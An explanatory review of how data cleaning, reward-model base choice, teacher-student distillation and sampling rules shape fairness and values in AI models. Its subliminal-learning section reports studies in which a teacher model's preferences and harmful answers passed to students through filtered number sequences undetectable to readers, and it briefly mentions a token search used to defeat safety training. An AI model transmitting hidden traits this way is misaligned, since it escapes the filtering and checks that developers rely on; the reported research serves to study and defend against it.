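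Bhatti and colleagues studied missing data in a more controlled way, by deleting entries from complete records. They used three popular datasets: German Credit, the Adult census data, and COMPAS, which covers people whom a US tool had scored for their risk of reoffending. They set missingness at 50%, a deliberately extreme level, and deleted entries in three ways: at random, more often for disadvantaged groups, and depending on the value being deleted. Then they either dropped the incomplete rows or filled the gaps with the most common value, a regression estimate, or values from similar people. They trained four types of model on each version and tested them all on complete records.

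Dropping rows gave the smallest gaps between groups on average, and filling with the most common value or the values of similar people gave the largest. When the deletion method mattered, the fairest combination was deleting more entries from disadvantaged groups and then dropping rows, even though one might have expected dropping to do the most harm there. This is possibly because the remaining rows are correct, while filled rows contain invented values.

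The next table shows whether the choice of method had a statistically significant effect on three measures of fairness and on accuracy.

| Dataset and groups | Fairness measures affected | Accuracy, averaged over model types | Accuracy, for some model types more than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 2 of 3 | changed | no clear change |
| German Credit, age | 3 of 3 | changed | no clear change |
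| Adult, sex | 3 of 3 | no clear change | changed |
| Adult, race | 1 of 3 | no clear change | changed |
| COMPAS, sex | 2 of 3 | no clear change | changed |
| COMPAS, race | 2 of 3 | changed | no clear change |

None of these rows is a clean example of a performance-neutral choice, because accuracy changed in some way in each. For the Adult data by sex, all three fairness measures changed while average accuracy held steady, but accuracy dropped when logistic regression was trained on data whose gaps were filled with values from similar people. That combination was also the least fair. In German Credit, by contrast, fairer combinations tended to be less accurate. For German Credit by sex and COMPAS by race, every significant p-value for fairness lies between 0.02 and 0.05, which is weak evidence among so many tests.

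Guha and colleagues also found that dropping incomplete rows did better on equal opportunity, and a 2021 study of six datasets by Fernando and colleagues found that filling the gaps gave higher accuracy and lower fairness. But a bank can drop rows only during training. When someone applies for a loan with the income field blank, the bank has to fill the gap or refuse to answer. The controlled study didn't test this case because all its test records were complete.

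Other recent work has not found a general rule either. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) ran 29,736 pipelines, including some in which the pattern of missing data changed between training and use. The trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and stability depended on the scenario. Two of the study's four researchers also worked on the study of automated cleaning, so it isn't a wholly independent check. Accuracy can also fall. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) searched for especially damaging patterns of error. With an error budget of 25% on a dataset about employees, the model ranked people worse than random guessing would, whichever of the tested cleaning methods was used.

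### How fairness researchers prepare their data

Researchers who study fairness also discard and merge groups when they prepare data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 publications. Of 69 publications that used the COMPAS dataset, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how researchers had handled its six racial categories. Researchers discarded some groups in 38 of these, merged some in 20, and left the data unchanged in one. Only two groups remained in 53. Only the publication that left the data unchanged kept Asian and Native American people as separate groups.

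These counts describe the data and don't show what happened to the models, but they do mean that a method that passed its fairness test on COMPAS has usually passed it for only two groups. Simson and colleagues accept that results for small groups are unstable, but recommend reporting them with a measure of uncertainty instead of removing them.

They also found a more basic mistake in ten of 22 publications on German Credit, which claimed to extract each person's sex from a column that doesn't contain the necessary information. Guha and colleagues derived sex from the column on marital status and sex, and Bhatti and colleagues also report results by sex for this dataset, so those results may not compare men with women.

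Simson and colleagues used a dataset on telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank to test whether preparation affects conclusions. Nine publications had prepared the data in seven different ways. The publications differed in which version of the dataset they used, whether they checked fairness by age, job or marital status, and where they drew the line between young and old. The team trained 13 models under each of the seven preparations and ranked them by performance and by fairness. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation between preparations was 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness, so a developer would have picked roughly the same models for performance each time but quite different ones for fairness.

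Some of that instability is unsurprising, because a model that treats age groups equally won't necessarily treat married and single people equally. The models' fairness scores were also closer together than their performance scores (average spreads of 0.10 and 0.20 on scales from 0 to 1), so chance could reorder them more easily. Rankings by another fairness measure, which compares only how often each group gets a positive prediction, were steadier.

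Few readers could have spotted such differences. Half of the 262 prediction experiments in the survey didn't fully state which columns the model had used, and only 39% of all the uses came with code. The main survey ended in 2021, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found that researchers still relied on much the same datasets and concentrated on race, sex and gender. None of the 2023 papers examined religion, and the check did not count how many had dropped or merged small groups.

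## What does a model inherit from the model it was built from or taught by?

Developers usually build a chatbot from a base model that another organisation has pretrained, and they often use yet another model to write or grade the training examples. They tend to choose both models for their cost, licence and benchmark scores, but either model can also pass on preferences that nobody selected.

### How a reward model shapes a chatbot

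A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of the people whose preferences it imitates. To build one, a developer takes a language model, usually one that already follows instructions, and replaces its last layer, which outputs a probability for every token, with a layer that outputs a single number. The developer then trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where human raters or another model have marked one answer as better. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

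P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))),

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that raters prefer the answer, and a lead of three points means 95%.

The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point. If training works perfectly, the finished chatbot gives an answer y with probability

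π_r(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where π_base is the model before this training, β sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question with "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 40% of the time, and the reward model scores "Freedom" one point higher. With β = 1, the share of "Freedom" rises to 64%. With β = 3, it rises to 93%.

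A base model can enter this formula twice, once as the chatbot's starting point and once through r, because the reward model also started as a language model. The penalty limits how far the reward can move the chatbot, but it doesn't correct the reward.

Developers often choose a reward model's base model by convention. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, the most popular test of reward models, were built on Meta's Llama 3 models in December 2024. The choice can affect performance. When the team trained reward models from 40 base models, the best model in each size class scored 3% to 14% higher than its Llama counterpart.

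The gaps between leading reward models can be smaller. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on a harder test, most of which asks for the one correct answer among four. Three reward models based on Google's Gemma 2 scored between 75.3 and 76.7, and one based on Llama 3.1 scored 73.9 with less than a third as many parameters. A developer with a tolerance of three points would treat these scores as tied. Malik and colleagues also found that results can get much worse when the reward model and the chatbot come from different lineages, which gives a developer with a Llama chatbot a practical reason to choose a Llama-based reward model. Both of the base model's routes into the formula would then probably have effects in the same direction.

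### Love and Freedom

A model's vocabulary is finite, so a reward model can score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten leading reward models with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each Gemma-based model scored about 256,000 tokens and each Llama-based model about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

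The rankings differed a great deal, even between reward models from the same developer. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the models' rankings differed. One Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens included "blacks", alongside "killers" and "massacres". The team suspects that training against harmful content taught reward models to mark down any mention of certain groups, because such mentions are common in hateful text.

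In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then measured the difference between Gemma and Llama systematically, using two dictionaries in which psychologists had sorted words by the values they express. The first covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, relationships with others ("friends", "family"). The second covers five moral themes, such as care and authority. Scoring a whole vocabulary for many prompts would have taken too much computing power, so they scored only dictionary words, 263 from the first dictionary and 2,040 from the second. They used the same ten reward models and 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

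When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which suggests that they reflect how the models value the ideas and not just how common the words are. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. With two bell curves that far apart, a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

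The difference is relative. The team also looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens among all those that the two families' vocabularies share:

| Average number in the top ten | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion tokens | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency tokens | 0 | 2.33 |

Even the Llama-based models had more communion tokens than agency tokens at the top.

The results for moral themes are harder to interpret. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, so they may score those words highly whatever the question.

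The ten existing models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, so size could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already be present in the models they started from. Christian and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 82 nouns from the first dictionary that appear in both models' vocabularies, measuring the probability each model assigned to each noun as an answer. Llama ranked agency nouns higher as answers for the best thing and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, while the reverse held for the worst thing. Both the instruction-following versions and the pretrained versions showed this pattern, although the pretrained versions had not yet been trained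 on anyone's preferences.

The team then looked for the largest differences between the two models without choosing the words in advance. The formula for the reward-tuned chatbot can be rearranged to do this. Given any two models π₁ and π₂, one can ask what reward would turn the first into the second. Apart from a scale factor and a constant for each prompt, the answer is

log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x).

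On its own, this log-ratio gives too much importance to junk. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce the token. If "Freedom" rises from 10% to 40%, the log-ratio is only 1.4. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

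mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The junk token now scores about 0.000000003 and "Freedom" scores 0.35.

To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". All ten words ranked in the top ten by the mixture-weighted log-ratio between the copy and the original. Weighting by the second model's probability alone worked equally well, but the team preferred the mixture because swapping the two models then exactly reverses the ranking.

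The vocabularies of Gemma and Llama share 85,517 tokens. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B was "Freedom". The tokens that most distinguished Gemma from Llama were a pair of asterisks used for bold type, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the gap generally grew with size. All 21 comparisons use the same prompt.

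The list also contains some awkward entries. "Friend", presumably the start of "Friendship", ranked sixth on Llama's side, and it belongs with communion. Because the list ranks first tokens rather than whole words, the third entry, "Un", could begin "Understanding", "Unity" or "Unlimited".

These comparisons trace the difference to pretraining or earlier, but Gemma and Llama differ in training text, architecture and training recipe. Nobody has yet shown which of those choices led one model to output "Love" and the other "Freedom".

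### Retraining on the same preferences

For a controlled test of inheritance, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models that differed only in their base, using the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both models in each pair had the same settings and the same preference data. The data came from two datasets that did not overlap. The researchers used about 77,000 comparisons from one and took samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from the other.

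With the first dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but the models still ranked these kinds of words differently, even though both had learned from the same judgements.

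Training on more preference data left a smaller gap at the end of training, and the source of the data made little difference. The team estimates that offsetting the difference between Gemma and Llama takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That figure may not apply to other base models. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models persisted at 106,000 comparisons, and on the first dataset it seemed to widen during training.

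Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this method may also have preserved the base model's preferences. No experiment has separated the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

The retraining shows that the choice of base model causes a difference in the reward model, because the team held everything else fixed. The team used fixed random seeds, so the retraining is weaker evidence of the size of that difference, which might vary from run to run. The team also compared the retrained models by their word rankings, not their accuracy, so the evidence that performance can stay level comes from the benchmark scores of other reward models.

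### Do one-word answers predict longer ones?

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Christian and colleagues also tested longer answers in their first study. They couldn't score every possible answer of several tokens, so they used a search method that researchers also use to find prompts that defeat safety training. It starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best answers it found, at lengths such as two and nine tokens, had the same general character as the best single tokens.

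This is some reassurance, but the search selects strings with extreme scores, whereas a chatbot writes ordinary sentences. The penalty in training also keeps the chatbot's writing close to what it would have written anyway. In an answer about tax law or a broken boiler, accuracy and clarity presumably affect the score far more than a slight preference for words about independence. The preference could matter more in advice on whether to leave a job or move closer to one's parents, where valuing agency leads to a different answer than valuing communion.

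A direct test would be to train two chatbots that differ only in their reward model's base, then compare their advice. Christian and colleagues didn't do this. They expect the difference to reach chatbots based on the formula and the top-ten tokens. They also cite a concurrent study by Murthy and colleagues (2026), which followed how language models trade one value against another during training on human preferences. In that study too, the gaps between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but didn't disappear.

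### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Gemma and Llama come from different companies, but reward models can also diverge when their base models share a recipe. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. For each of three tasks, the team then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in conversation, and writing summaries faithful to the source.

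The 25 models were nearly indistinguishable on familiar data. At the largest size, they agreed with human preferences about summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points across all sizes and tasks.

The team then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For Reddit summaries and helpful conversation, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time, while random picks would differ 94% of the time. Some of those disagreements may be between answers of equal quality. But reward models with a different pretraining seed also scored the chosen answers significantly lower than reward models with the same seed did, which suggests that models from one pretraining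 run share mistakes that models from other runs don't make.

Training a chatbot against one reward model made the reward models disagree more, especially when the penalty was weak, because the chatbot moved toward answers unlike those in the preference data. This is a case of underspecification in which a second model, the chatbot, learns from the underspecified reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models reduced the problem, and more so when the five had different pretraining seeds. Errors common to all five remained. Chatbots trained for factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

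Later work found a systematic effect in addition to this random one. The difference between Llama and Gemma recurs across sizes, versions and preference datasets, so it is a case of value encoding. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because a company pretrains a large model once and publishes it, and everyone who builds on it inherits the random effects of the same seed. If half of the leading reward models start from one family, combining several of them may offer less protection than one would expect from their number.

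### Learning from a teacher

Developers also pass on a model's behaviour through distillation, where they train a student model on a teacher model's outputs. The Olmo 3 team did a version of this when it took its favoured answers from a Qwen model. A student trained on a teacher's prose will pick up some of its style and opinions, and a developer can try to filter out the parts that seem undesirable.

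Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that filtering may not be enough. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version later published in *Nature*. The team instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to favour an animal or tree, such as the owl, and then had it generate only numbers. They trained a student model on those numbers and asked it for its favourites. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed to students through computer code. The team calls this effect subliminal learning.

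In another test, the teacher model gave harmful answers. Students trained on its number sequences were more likely to give harmful answers too, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that the filter had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that had generated the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones came from a teacher with a given trait. If so, the numbers have no meaning that a reader could learn to spot, though they may still have a statistical pattern.

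The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and a theoretical result by Cloud and colleagues offers a reason. In simplified form, let both models start from the same parameters, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

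ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, and it usually brings them closer. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about, so a student can move toward a preference for owls while it learns to continue lists of numbers.

The result guarantees the direction in which the student's parameters move but not how far, so they may move too little to change its answers. The guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different parameters than the teacher did, though transfer is still possible.

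### What carries the trait

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how a teacher's trait passes to a student through steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behaviour in a certain direction. The team calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between a model's activity with and without an instruction such as "You love cats". A student trained on numbers the teacher wrote developed a similar vector. When the team cancelled the student's shift in that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. When it removed the vector from the teacher while the teacher was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost no preference for cats.

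This account also explains why some traits fail to transfer. The team tested 16 animals. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering had no effect for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and none of these four traits passed to a student. For the other animals, stronger steering generally went with stronger transfer.

A teacher model may transmit more than its own preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes teachers that favoured a given colour, such as emerald, and reports that a related trait can sometimes increase more in the student than the teacher's own trait does. Developers therefore have a reason to test for a range of traits, since a test for emerald alone could miss the change.

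It is also unclear what the student acquires. Most experiments use a teacher that likes something, such as owls, and count how often the student names it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that this count can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. A teacher that dislikes owls could help separate the two. The harmful answers are harder to explain as a tendency to mention a topic.

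### How robust is the effect?

Several teams have since looked for the limits of subliminal learning, and they disagree. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a setting called rank. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

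How strongly the trait showed also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A developer who tested the student without the prompt would have seen little sign of the trait.

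Others dispute that LoRA is responsible. Lawrence Feng argues in a 2026 blog post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, that the apparent limits come from other settings. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all its parameters without LoRA. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, but whether it appears depends on settings that developers often leave at their defaults.

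Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need a common starting point. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no favourite. They used many combinations of training settings and counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

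| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

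All of these percentages are above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does. Transfer was much stronger when the models shared one, however. The medians also exclude runs with little effect, so typical transfer between different models was smaller than the medians.

Part of the signal was in how often the biased teacher used each number. The team measured these frequencies, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers removed most of the effect in a version of GPT-4.1, so the signal may lie in the frequencies in some models and in the order of the numbers in others.

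In the Pythia experiments, long training on numbers made the students and the controls worse at predicting ordinary text by similar amounts, but only the students acquired the preference. A developer who compared the two groups on text prediction alone would have had little reason to prefer one teacher to the other.

Distillation in industry often gives the student more information than a list of numbers does. In one popular method, the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This happens partly because the probabilities cover animal names even where the text never mentions an animal. In a related experiment, transfer fell sharply when the team excluded those names from training.

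The effect also extends beyond text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models of 2 to 7 billion parameters passed on preferences about animals and human faces through an unrelated task with images and numbers, and that more training data made the transfer stronger. Preferences about faces are closer than a fondness for owls to the biases that matter in hiring or policing. However, most of the evidence still concerns simple preferences, and Cloud and colleagues say it is unknown how more complex traits would transfer.

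## How do sampling defaults change what a model learns and says?

During training, a sampling rule determines how often the model is trained on each kind of text, which affects the model's parameters. After training, another rule picks each word of an answer from the model's probabilities. This second rule changes what people get from the model but not its parameters, unless the answers are later used for training. Developers often take sampling rules from earlier projects, as the Olmo 3 team did with its temperature and top-p.

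### Rebalancing languages

A multilingual model has far more text to learn from in some languages than in others. To narrow the gap, developers raise each language's share of the text to a power α between 0 and 1, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

new share of language i = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α,

where nᵢ is the original share. Suppose language A has 90 billion tokens and language B has 10 billion. With α = 0.3, the two terms are 0.9^0.3 = 0.969 and 0.1^0.3 = 0.501, and dividing each by their sum gives 66% and 34%. The next table also shows how often the model goes through each language's text if the developer trains it on 100 billion tokens in total.

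| α | Share of A | Share of B | Passes through A | Passes through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 18% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 34% | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.6 | 5.0 |

The increase in B's share comes from repeating its text. At α = 0.3, training goes through all of B's text more than three times and skips about a quarter of A's. A rarer language's text repeats even more. If the original shares were 99% and 1%, the same exponent would raise the smaller language's share to 20%, and training would go through all of its text 20 times. A model usually learns less from a repeated page than from a new one, so speakers of B probably gain less than the new share suggests.

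An average score can hide this trade. Suppose changing α from 1 to 0.3 lowers accuracy in A from 80% to 78% and raises it in B from 60% to 62%. The unweighted average stays at 70%, so a developer who checks only that number will consider the exponent neutral. But if each language is weighted by its amount of text, the average falls by 1.6 points.

Those accuracy figures are invented. Measuring real ones would require training runs that differ only in α, with each language scored separately. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM produced almost identical average scores but opposite strengths, so a similar trade-off between languages is plausible, though it may be much larger or smaller.

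The exponent also applies to each language as a whole. African American Language counts as English, so when a developer reduces the share of English, the dialect's share falls too, however rare it already was. And the exponent can't restore a language that an earlier filter removed, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

### Temperature

Temperature uses the same formula on the probabilities of the next token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so the odds between two options become

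(p₁ / p₂)^(1/T).

An α of 0.3 is therefore equivalent to a temperature of about 3.3. But developers tend to set both below 1, which has opposite effects. An α below 1 gives rare languages a larger share, while a temperature below 1 makes rare words rarer.

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2. If a model gives one option 60% and another 40%, their new shares are in the ratio of 0.36 to 0.16, and the second option falls to 31%. An option that starts at 10% loses proportionally more:

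| Temperature | Option at 40% | Option at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Top-p can then remove the less likely option entirely. With the Olmo 3 evaluation settings, a temperature of 0.6 turns a 90/10 split into 97.5/2.5. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the more likely option alone exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so the other never appears.

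A low sampling temperature makes words that were already more likely even more likely, regardless of which group they describe. The same setting can therefore produce more women in stories about nurses and fewer in stories about engineers.

### Models that fill in masked words

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps. At each step, the software draws a candidate token for every masked position, then selects which candidates to keep. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) examined how that selection affects who appears in the text, using two open models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

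By default, LLaDA keeps the candidates that had the highest probability. Suppose a position has a 60% chance of "he" and a 40% chance of "she", and the candidates at competing positions have probabilities of around 50%. If the software draws "he", it keeps the word. If it draws "she", it keeps words at other positions instead, leaves this one masked and draws again at the next step, when "he" could come up. Che and colleagues call this kind of rule "peeking" because the software checks which word it drew before keeping or rejecting it. In one real step, a position that had drawn "She" ranked 25th out of 28. It would have ranked third if the software had ranked positions by the probability of their most likely word, whether or not it had drawn that word.

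Che and colleagues express the effect as a change in odds. For two words v and w at one position,

P(v) / P(w) = [q(v) / q(w)] × Γ, where Γ = Σₜ Sₜ aₜ(v) / Σₜ Sₜ aₜ(w).

Here q is the probability of drawing a word after any temperature adjustment, Sₜ is the probability that the position is still masked at step t, and aₜ(v) is the probability that the software keeps v after drawing it. A rule that ignores which word was drawn is equally likely to keep either word, so Γ is 1. Under a peeking rule, Γ is at least 1 whenever v is the more probable word.

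The team estimated Γ from the rates at which the software kept majority and minority pronouns. The estimate was about 2.3 for LLaDA and about 50 for Dream, with a confidence interval from 21 to 185 for Dream. At a temperature of 1, a Γ of 2.3 reduces a 40% option to 22%. At a temperature of 0.5, the temperature and the rule together reduce the same option to about 16%. The formula assumes that words elsewhere in the text don't affect the position, which is rarely true of a pronoun in a story.

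### Women in LLaDA's stories

To separate the sampler's effect from the model's own leaning, Che and colleagues estimated what the model would write if nothing distorted its probabilities. They ran it once on a fully masked text, found the early position where a gendered pronoun was most likely, and compared the probabilities of female and male pronouns there. They then checked this estimate against 120 stories for each of 60 occupations, generated with a slow procedure that should reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. The two measures ranked the occupations almost identically (correlations of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream), although the estimate took one run of the network per occupation instead of 11,520.

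For the main experiment, they wrote three prompts for each occupation and generated 20 stories per prompt with each sampling rule, at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. Another language model labelled the main character's gender. People checked a sample of 200 stories and found that 98.5% of the labels were correct.

LLaDA's initial probability that a manager would be a woman was 66%. With the default sampling rule, 21% of its stories about managers had a female manager.

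The main cause of that result appears to be the order in which LLaDA writes. It first fills in the positions where it is most confident, and the words it writes there tend to suggest a man. By the time it reaches the first pronoun, "he" may have become the more likely word, and peeking then amplifies this new majority. Peeking alone can't explain the result because it favours the majority option, which for managers was a woman, so it should have produced more than 66% women.

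In a test of this, LLaDA began stories either in order of confidence or in random order, then finished all of them in random order. For occupations that started near 50/50, 69% of the stories begun in order of confidence had a male main character, compared with 49% of those begun in random order. The difference has a wide confidence interval, from 7 to 29 points. In Dream, stories shifted toward men under every order, including a random one, so the mechanism isn't the same in all such models.

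Developers can make a diffusion model faster by having it keep several tokens per step, but this makes the shift larger. For the same near-even occupations, LLaDA's male share was 55% with one token per step and 80% with four. Someone who changed this setting to reduce waiting times would also have changed the gender balance of the stories.

Managers are an extreme case. Che and colleagues observed 21% women for managers, but the line they fitted across all occupations would predict about 60% for an occupation that starts at 66%. The slope of this line is a better summary. It measures, on a log-odds scale, how strongly the sampler exaggerates the model's leaning. Stories follow the initial probabilities at a slope of 1, but a slope of 2 squares the odds, so an initial 80% (4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1).

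| Sampling rule | LLaDA: slope | LLaDA: change in fluency | Dream: slope | Dream: change in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 2.17 | −0.20 | 3.48 | −0.45 |
| Peeking | 1.80 | 0 | 2.97 | 0 |
| Same order of confidence, no peeking | 1.53 | −0.59 | 2.33 | −0.16 |
| Random order | 1.49 | +0.56 | 2.16 | −0.15 |
| Gender drawn first | 1.04 | +0.45 | 1.05 | +0.30 |

Another language model rated fluency from 1 to 5, and the scores are shown relative to the peeking rule's score. LLaDA peeks by default. Dream offers peeking as an option, but its example code uses a rule that doesn't peek.

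Even without peeking, the slopes are well above 1, largely because the temperature is low. For an occupation that starts at 80%, LLaDA's slopes of 1.80 with peeking and 1.53 without give 92% and 89%, leaving aside the general shift toward men. At a temperature of 1, the rules differ much more, at 92% with peeking and 74% without. Raising the temperature makes the software draw minority words more often, but a peeking rule keeps rejecting them, so a user who turns it up to get more varied characters will see little change.

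### The one-line change and a fuller fix

Removing peeking from LLaDA requires changing one line of code. The original line scores each position by the probability of the word drawn, and the new line scores it by the highest probability of any word at that position. At a temperature of 0, the two lines give identical results because the software always draws the most probable word.

Whether this choice is performance-neutral depends on how many tokens the model writes per step. In the main experiment, where LLaDA wrote two tokens per step, the new line lowered its fluency by 0.59 points, a drop few developers would ignore. With one token per step, fluency was 4.99 with peeking and 4.98 without, while the difference in slope stayed at 0.28 (with an interval from 0.09 to 0.60). At that slower setting, choosing between the two lines comes close to a textbook case of encoding values without changing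 performance, at least if fluency is the only measure.

The change also leaves the order of writing as it was, so the shift toward men remains. Che and colleagues therefore propose Fork-First Sampling, which sets the character's gender before the model writes anything else. The method draws a gender from the model's initial probabilities, places the matching pronoun where the subject of a sentence is likely to be, and uses the usual sampler for the rest. This takes one extra run of the network, or about 2% more computation at 48 steps. A developer can also replace the model's probabilities with a target such as 50/50. With a target set, both models came within 1.4 points of it, and at least 98% of the stories kept the assigned gender.

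Stating the gender in the prompt also reached the target, but the stories became less fluent, and about 3% described the character's gender as unusual, compared with under 0.5% by default. Fork-First Sampling requires developers to know in advance which word matters, and that word has to be a single token, so the method doesn't cover names. The researchers describe the 50/50 target as a normative choice. Following the initial probabilities isn't neutral either, since in LLaDA they correlate at 0.80 with women's actual shares of US occupations.

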